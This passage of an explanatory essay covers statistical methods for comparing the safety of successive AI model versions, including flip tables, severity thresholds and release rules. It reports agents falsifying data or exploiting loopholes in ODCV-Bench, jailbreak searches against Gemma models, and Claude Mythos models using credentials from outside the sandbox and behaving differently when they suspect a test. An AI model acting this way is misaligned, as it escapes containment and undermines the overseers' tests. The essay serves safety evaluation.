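| Qwen 3-Max to 3.6-Max | 35.4% to 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) | 1.49 to 1.18 |
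| Gemini 3.0 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 55.6% to 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) | 2.35 to 1.82 |

The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT have intervals that exclude zero. GPT's increase would be borderline after correcting for nine comparisons. This is good evidence that a newer model can do worse, but weak evidence of how often that happens.

Because the scenarios are identical, Li and colleagues could count how many runs changed in each direction, but they don't publish those counts for successive versions. Based on the totals, between 11 and 17 of GPT's 80 runs must have become violations. For Gemini, the number could be from zero to about 30, even though its overall rate fell.

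The published results include flips between models of different sizes. Moving from the smaller to the larger gpt-oss model turned ten safe runs into violations and four violations into safe runs. Each model ran each version of a scenario only once, so some of these flips may be due to chance.

The benchmark is too small for a useful breakdown by subject. Nineteen scenarios concern healthcare, and the other five subjects have four or five each. Behavior can also vary so widely within a subject that an average describes individual scenarios poorly. For example, 66.7% of runs were violations in a research task where models prepared data for a journal submission, compared with 4.5% in one where they did nearly the same work for a grant renewal.

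### New attacks for each model

Only a study that gives both models identical inputs can show which prompts got worse. The multimodal study, ODCV-Bench, and Hu and colleagues' 600-prompt comparison all do this. A search for new attacks on each model instead measures how easily that search can find a weakness.

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran such a search on four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. Each search began from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and ran three times per model with different random seeds. The table gives average attack success rates, with a separate test of the original 400 requests in the last row:

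| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Original 400 requests, no search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 4 has the lowest overall rate, but its rate for misinformation is about seven times that of Gemma 1. Its near-zero rate for cybercrime more than offsets this in the average.

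The category figures are uncertain. The three searches on Gemma 2 gave cybercrime rates of 11%, 81% and 50%. Every search on Gemma 3 found a higher overall rate than any search on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But there are only 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, so a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.10. Mitra therefore doesn't claim statistical significance.

The grader's labels are another source of uncertainty. A larger model agreed with 34 of the 46 harmful labels it checked. For misinformation, it agreed with only six of nine.

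The last row of the table directly compares the two models on fixed prompts. If Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 each answered all 400, between 24 and 45 requests that drew no harmful response from Gemma 2 drew one from Gemma 3. This range is much narrower than any the searches could provide.

Mitra also replayed the attacks found against each model on the other three. Attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on that model but only 2.4% on Gemma 4. Attacks transferred poorly in every direction, including from newer models to older ones, so this drop doesn't by itself show that Gemma 4 fixed Gemma 3's weaknesses. The search had selected attacks for their success against one model, so they were likely to do worse against any other.

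### Turning reasoning off

Operators often shorten or disable a model's reasoning to save time and money. Each setting needs its own comparison, because a change that is large with reasoning off may not show up with it on.

Kaplan first ran a null test to check how much his scores varied when nothing had changed. Each version of a model answered every question twice, and he compared the averages of the two sets of answers. On self-interest, the two averages typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for two of 40 versions, which is what chance would produce. Because a null test compares averages, answers that flip in opposite directions can cancel out. It therefore doesn't replace a measurement of self-disagreement, which counts those flips.

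He then trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice with different shares of harmful answers. The table shows the change in how often each version gave the safer answer on self-interest, compared with a version trained only on correct advice:

| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
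| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have seen a score of 75% and no detectable change. The test was precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 3 points in that setting, but the same model lost 30 points with reasoning off.

In a separate test of the 75% version, about 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before it was complete, reduced the loss from 21 points to 5. Kaplan suggests that reasoning may allow the original safety training to take effect again, or that training on answers without reasoning mainly affected answers given without it. The loss also shrank partly because reasoning brought all versions close to a perfect score, which left less room for differences.

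These were deliberate attempts to damage two small models, so ordinary updates to larger models may not produce effects of the same size. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests was also too small to detect changes below 11 to 23 points, depending on the setting. Even so, if users can turn reasoning off, the developer should compare the old and new models with it off as well as on.

### How the severity threshold changes the result

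The rule for what counts as a pass can change which of two models looks safer. In the multimodal study, the attack success rates for seven of the eight models match the share of ratings above "not at all harmful". The full ratings for the GPT models give a different picture from the 8-point rise:

| Rating | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all harmful | 80.8% | 73.4% |
| Mildly harmful | 4.0% | 13.9% |
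| Moderately harmful | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| Very harmful | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Extremely harmful | 5.2% | 1.4% |

The increase comes mostly from mildly harmful ratings. If only moderate or worse harm counted as a failure, GPT-5 would be the safer model, with a failure rate of 12.7% against 15.2%. Claude's decline in safety is more robust, because its rate of moderate or worse harm also rose, from 5.7% to 8.2%.

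Ford and colleagues used 17 raters for the older models and 12 for the newer ones. Raters disagreed most often over whether a response was harmless or mildly harmful, so a stricter second group could explain some of the increase in ratings of mildly harmful.

The lowest rating also covers both stock refusals and responses that engage with the request harmlessly. Stock refusals made up 62.8% of GPT-4o's ratings but only 0.4% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 mostly engaged harmlessly, which may be better for users, but the study had no set of harmless requests to measure this.

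A threshold can also hide improvements. In ODCV-Bench, GLM's average severity fell from 1.96 to 0.92, and the interval for the change excluded zero, but its violation rate fell by only 5.4 points. Some of the improvement must have come from runs that were already below the violation threshold. On the benchmark's scale, 2 means negligence, 3 means exploiting a loophole to meet a target, 4 means falsifying data, and 5 covers systemic fraud or hiding reports of physical harm. A run that moves from 5 to 3 therefore improves substantially without changing the violation rate.

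### Tables of movement between severity levels

Separate totals for each severity level don't show which prompts changed level, so the developer needs a larger version of the two-by-two table. Hu and colleagues built one to compare prompts with responses. People rated 1,250 prompts and the responses to them as safe, low, medium or high in severity. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. Of the 40 responses that were more severe, 32 answered prompts rated safe.

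Their table doesn't compare an old model with a new one, since each prompt went to only one of two models. A developer who used such a table to compare successive models could also miss a decline. Suppose a prompt is high in severity, the old model's response is safe, and the new model's is medium. Both responses are less severe than the prompt, so both count as reductions.

The adaptation is to put the old model's response in the rows and the new model's in the columns. Here is an invented set of severity ratings for the running example, in which only a safe response passes:

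| Old model's response | New: safe | New: low | New: medium | New: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 860 | 22 | 10 | 8 | 900 |
| Low | 45 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 64 |
| Medium | 12 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 26 |
| High | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 920 | 42 | 22 | 16 | 1,000 |

The 49 responses to the right of the diagonal became more severe, and the 70 to the left became less severe. The pass rate still rises from 90% to 92%, but high-severity responses increase from 10 to 16. A pass-or-fail table counts the 40 prompts that both models fail as unchanged, although the new response is more severe on nine of them and less severe on ten.

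The developer can apply McNemar's test at any threshold. Thirteen prompts entered the high-severity category and seven left it, which gives a p-value of 0.26. That is weak evidence of a general increase, but the 13 prompts are few enough for someone to read and retest.

An average severity score is less useful because it depends on the weight given to each severity level. If safe, low, medium and high responses score 0, 1, 2 and 3, the average falls from 0.146 to 0.134. If high scores 10 instead, because one detailed weapons recipe matters more than several rude remarks, the average rises from 0.216 to 0.246. The developer should choose the weights before the test and publish the full table so that readers can apply their own.

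A second run of the old model gives a baseline for this table, as it does for flips. If eight prompts go from a safe response to a high-severity one between two runs of the old model, the eight in the table above are not evidence of a change between models.

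## Reporting the comparison and deciding on release

After running both models twice and reading the worst responses, a developer has to write up the results and decide whether to release the new model. Some readers want to know how much harm the update will prevent, while others rely on one particular prompt, so the developer can't inform both groups with the same figure.

### A report for the running example

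The report should begin with the test conditions: the versions of both models, the system prompt, the temperature, the reasoning setting, the grader and the dates. It should also state where the prompts came from, because using prompts the old model failed in the past will bias the comparison in the new model's favor. The table below gives the results for the 1,000 harmful requests. Its last row adds an invented check in which a person read the 13 responses that newly reached high severity and agreed with the grader on 11.

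| Result | A statement it supports | A statement it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates: 90% (old), 92% (new) | The new model passed more of these prompts. | The new model will handle 92% of users' harmful requests safely. |
| Average change: +2.0 points (95% interval 0.04 to 3.96) | The average very probably did not fall by more than a point. | Every prompt became 2 points safer. |
| Flips: 40 from pass to fail, 60 from fail to pass | In one run, the new model failed 40 prompts that the old one passed. | Exactly 40 prompts got worse. |
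| Self-disagreement: 6% (old), 5% (new) | Two runs of the same model also produce flips. | About 28 of the 40 negative flips were luck and 12 were real. |
| Minimum share of worsened prompts: 1.25% (interval 0.3% to 2.2%) | At least a few prompts became less likely to pass. | About 1% of prompts got worse. |
| High-severity responses: 13 new, 11 confirmed by a reader | The new model gave seriously harmful answers to at least 11 prompts that the old one had handled better. | The new model gives seriously harmful answers more often in general. |

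The self-disagreement row is easy to misuse. Subtracting the 28 flips expected by chance from the 40 gives 12, which is only a minimum for the number of worsened prompts, and some worsened prompts may not be among the 40.

The report should also list the four counts (860, 40, 60 and 40) and give the same results for harmless requests in a second table.

### Correcting common misstatements

In the running example, the statement "2% of prompts improved" gives too low a figure. The double runs show that at least 3.25% of prompts became more likely to pass, before allowing for sampling error. This minimum is half the sum of the average squared change and the average change: (4.5% + 2%) ÷ 2 = 3.25%.

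It is accurate to report that a prompt drawn at random from the set is more likely to pass under the new model. This does not mean that the new model is safer on any given prompt, because it does worse on some of them.

"The new model is 2% safer" is ambiguous. The pass rate rose by 2 percentage points, but failures fell from 100 to 80, a 20% reduction. A developer could choose whichever figure sounds better, so the report should give both failure counts.

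### How Anthropic describes change between models

Anthropic's recent system cards mostly summarize changes in words. Claude Opus 5 "performs comparably" to Opus 4.8 across the usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety and bias evaluations, according to its July 2026 card. In September, Anthropic called Opus 5.5 "broadly comparable" to Opus 5 on a similar group of tests but listed some differences. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. It also responded harmlessly to single requests slightly less often, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

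Naming the categories that got worse is more useful than giving an average alone, because it shows readers where to look. But the summary doesn't include the size of these changes or the number of prompts that got better or worse. It also describes a small decline on election integrity as within the margin of error without naming a statistical test.

Opus 5 had also scored lower than Opus 4.8 on single harmful requests, and illegal substances accounted for part of that decline as well. The rate has now fallen in two successive updates, and Anthropic described the overall results as comparable both times. Comparing Opus 5.5 directly with Opus 4.8 would show the combined decline.

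The September card also reports that Opus 5.5 was less cautious as an agent in coding and computer-use settings. Of the models tested, it helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. Readers need both results, because the first alone would make the update look like a clear improvement and the second alone would make it look like a clear decline.

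Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the newest release, from November, as two versions of one underlying model, with stricter safeguards in Fable against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1.

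These totals are more informative than most. If both models faced the same scenarios once each, at most 3.1% of scenarios went from safe to unsafe, and at least 17.9% went from unsafe to safe. However, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict, so some of the improvement may appear only in tests.

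Help Net Security also reports about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. This is another net figure, and it doesn't show whether the newer safeguards block some requests that the older ones allowed, or how many of the requests no longer blocked were harmless.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi sees "noticeable slippage" on some of the safeguard measures in the new system card, although most of the rates are still very high. He suspects that the model is often right and the grading rubric wrong. Anthropic could check this by having people read the responses to the prompts that went from pass to fail, without telling them which model wrote each response.

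### Total harm and searches for weak prompts

Someone who wants to predict total harm should use the average change, but weighted by how often people make each kind of request and how much damage a bad answer does. Suppose that real harmful requests are 20% cybercrime, 20% hate, 25% drugs, 34% self-harm and 1% weapons. With the category changes from the running example, the weighted change is then

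0.20 × 6 + 0.20 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 − 0.34 × 7.5 − 0.01 × 10 = −1.3 points

The 2-point gain has become a loss, though with a standard error of 1.4 points it could easily be chance.

Severity weights can make the result much less certain. If a harmful answer about weapons counts 100 times as much as any other, the weapons category contributes −10 to the sum instead of −0.1. The standard error of that contribution also grows a hundredfold, from about 0.1 to 9.7. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the 20 weapons prompts, and the developer needs to write more of them before relying on it.

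A person searching for a way to get a harmful answer cares about every remaining failure, whether old or new. In single runs, the old model failed on 100 prompts and the new one on 80. Someone trying prompts from the set at random would need about 10 attempts on average to find a failure in the old model and 12.5 in the new one, which is only a small improvement against a determined attacker.

Attackers can also repeat a prompt. In the double runs, the old model failed at least once on 130 prompts and the new model on 105. With more attempts, the new model could fail on more prompts than the old one. In the pattern where 800 prompts worsen slightly and 100 improve greatly, the old model only ever fails on 100 prompts, but someone who tries each prompt 20 times should get a harmful answer from the new model on about 613.

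### People who rely on a tested prompt

Negative flips matter most to people who have learned when to trust the old model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to the hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. Its developer replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so she may now make worse decisions about them.

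Bansal and colleagues tested this effect with a game in which paid online workers judged whether 150 objects were defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended an answer for each. The worker could accept the recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or choose a calculation that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a rule that workers could learn, such as failing on blue squares.

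Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. The workers did better when the update introduced no new kinds of error, but when it introduced new ones, they did worse than they would have with the old version, because they had to learn the rule again. A worker who knew the old rule perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. If all of Marvin's errors after the update fell on objects where the worker had learned to trust it, following the old rule would earn them only 0.2 cents.

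Their compatibility score is the share of the old system's correct answers that the new one also gets right, which is 95.6% in the running example. They retrained classifiers for three tasks, including predicting deaths in the hospital, on 5,000 examples instead of 200. Every classifier improved overall, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

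The experiment only partly applies to safety testing. Workers could see an object's color and shape and learn when to distrust Marvin, whereas users rarely know what a model's unsafe answers have in common. The closest equivalent to these workers is a company that tests a chatbot on 50 questions about self-harm, finds it safe and deploys it to schools. A negative flip on one of those questions invalidates the company's test result, and a gain on cybercrime requests does not make up for it.

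Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied the same problem in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, released in 2022 and 2023. They asked five models to label comments as toxic or not, using two sets of comments and four versions of the instructions, which gave 80 comparisons between an older and a newer model. Overall, 10.9% of the labels went from right to wrong. Accuracy rose in 33 of the 80 comparisons, but in 29 of those at least one correct label became wrong.

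A threshold of one wrong label in a set of 174 or 1,000 comments is very easy to meet, so the 10.9% figure is better evidence. The study also shows that an update's effect depends on how the user words the instructions. One update lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with the simplest instructions and raised it by 5.1 points with instructions that included examples. A company that adds its own system prompt should therefore rerun its tests with that prompt rather than rely on the developer's comparison.

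### Should losses count if the average improves?

Doctors often treat causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this distinction into a formula, which measures the harm an action does to a person by how much better off they would have been under some default action, such as no treatment.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients recover, but half of those killed by the second would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of patients while the first harms none. Richens and colleagues prove that the change in average welfare equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm, which is 30% − 0% for the first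 drug and 40% − 10% for the second. Because the two changes are equal, a decision-maker has to give harm extra weight to prefer the first drug.

The same weighting is easy to apply to prompts. In the running example, the average loss in pass probability is at least 1.25 points, from the double runs. It is at most 4 points, the share of negative flips, because a fall from p to q can never exceed p × (1 − q). The average gain is always 2 points larger than the loss, so the gain is between 1.5 and 2.6 times the loss. Someone who counts a loss as up to 1.5 times as important as an equal gain should therefore accept the new model, and someone who counts it as more than 2.6 times as important should keep the old one. (Sampling error would widen this range.)

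Sawant and Stensrud (2026), in *Counterfactual harm*, a counter-argument with the same main title, object that counting the people harmed can rank options in a circle. They compare three invented options for latent tuberculosis:

- Without treatment, one-sixth of patients die within a year and the others still have latent disease.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop extensively drug-resistant disease.
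- With weak antibiotics, one-sixth are cured without side effects and the others develop a less resistant form.

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than untreated. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients benefit as are harmed would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse than no treatment by the same rule. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to give each outcome a value and compare averages, which can't produce a circular ranking.

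Successive models can have the same problem. Here, each update improves two of the three prompts, and the third update brings back the first model:

| Prompt | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 1 again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| C | 90% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Average | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A developer who releases a model whenever more prompts improve than worsen would approve all three updates without making any progress. The objection is therefore a good reason not to base release decisions on the share of worsened prompts.

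A developer can still give losses extra weight. Suppose it requires the average gain to be at least twice the average loss. If the updates from model 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 both pass, a direct update from 1 to 3 must pass too, because its losses can't exceed the losses from the two steps combined. The circle comes from ignoring the size of each change, which Richens and colleagues' measure includes.

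The alternative also depends on the values chosen. Sawant and Stensrud show that changing the values assigned to the six tuberculosis outcomes can produce any ranking of the three treatments. Similarly, changing the severity weights can reverse the conclusion about an update.

They also stress that nobody can observe the same patient under two treatments. Tests on prompts largely avoid this problem because both models can answer the same prompt. But each model's answers vary, so if every chance change from pass to fail counted as harm, replacing a model with an exact copy would count as harmful. The account therefore makes sense for prompts only if harm means a fall in the probability of passing.

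The moral argument for extra weight is also weaker here than in medicine. Doctors are responsible for deaths caused by a drug in a way they are not for deaths caused by the disease, but a developer is responsible for both the old model's failures and the new one's. If the default is no model at all, all 100 failures before the update and all 80 after it may count as harm, and the new model causes less of it. The argument for extra weight is strongest when a user relied on a tested prompt and had no warning that the model's response to it would change.

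### Three kinds of release rule

A developer could base the release decision on the average, on the number of worsened prompts, or on a short list of prompts that the model must never fail. The table applies these rules to the running example, using two different limits on the number of worsened prompts.

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The interval for the average change must lie above −1 point | 0.04 to 3.96 points | Release |
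| No more than 3% of prompts may go from pass to fail | 4% | Hold |
| Hold if the interval for the minimum share of worsened prompts lies above 1% | 0.3% to 2.2% | Release |
| The new model must pass all 20 weapons prompts | At least 3 failures | Hold |

A margin on the average is the best guide to total harm, provided the prompts resemble real use. A developer can game it by changing the mix of prompts. For example, doubling the number of cybercrime prompts, with the same flip rates, would raise the average change from 2.0 to 3.1 points. The margin can also block a harmless update by chance. If the models were equally safe and 10% of prompts flipped, the update would fail to meet a 1-point margin about 83% of the time on a test of 1,000 prompts.

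The 3% limit on negative flips is a poor rule because the flip rate mostly measures noise. If the developer compared the old model with itself, the flip rate would exceed the limit nearly half the time. Adding 1,000 easy prompts that both models always pass would halve the new model's flip rate to 2% and reverse the decision.

The other version allows for noise, but it can miss many small losses. It also rewards weak testing, because a developer who uses few prompts will get an interval so wide that the rule never blocks a release.

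Ma and colleagues argue against treating every prompt as a separate test, because so many individual results change with each update. They recommend setting thresholds for groups of similar inputs instead. That is sensible for most prompts, but a group average could hide a new failure on a request about nerve agents. A short list of prompts that every new model must pass would catch it.

A developer can train the model on the listed prompts until it refuses those exact words, so the test should use new wordings that the training team has not seen. Requiring zero failures also makes the test harder to pass as the developer samples more answers. If the model has a 1% chance of failing each of the 20 prompts, it will probably pass when it answers each one once, but it has an 87% chance of at least one failure when it answers each one ten times. The developer should therefore set the number of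 answers and the highest acceptable failure rate in advance.

Each rule needs a matching test on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass all four.

In the running example, the developer should hold the release until it has retested the three weapons prompts that went from pass to fail, with perhaps 50 new answers from each model. If the old model almost always passes them and the new one often fails, the developer should fix the new model before releasing it. If both fail about equally often, the changes were due to chance, and keeping the old model would be no safer. The old model also failed at least one weapons prompt that the new model passed, so both may need an additional safeguard for these requests.
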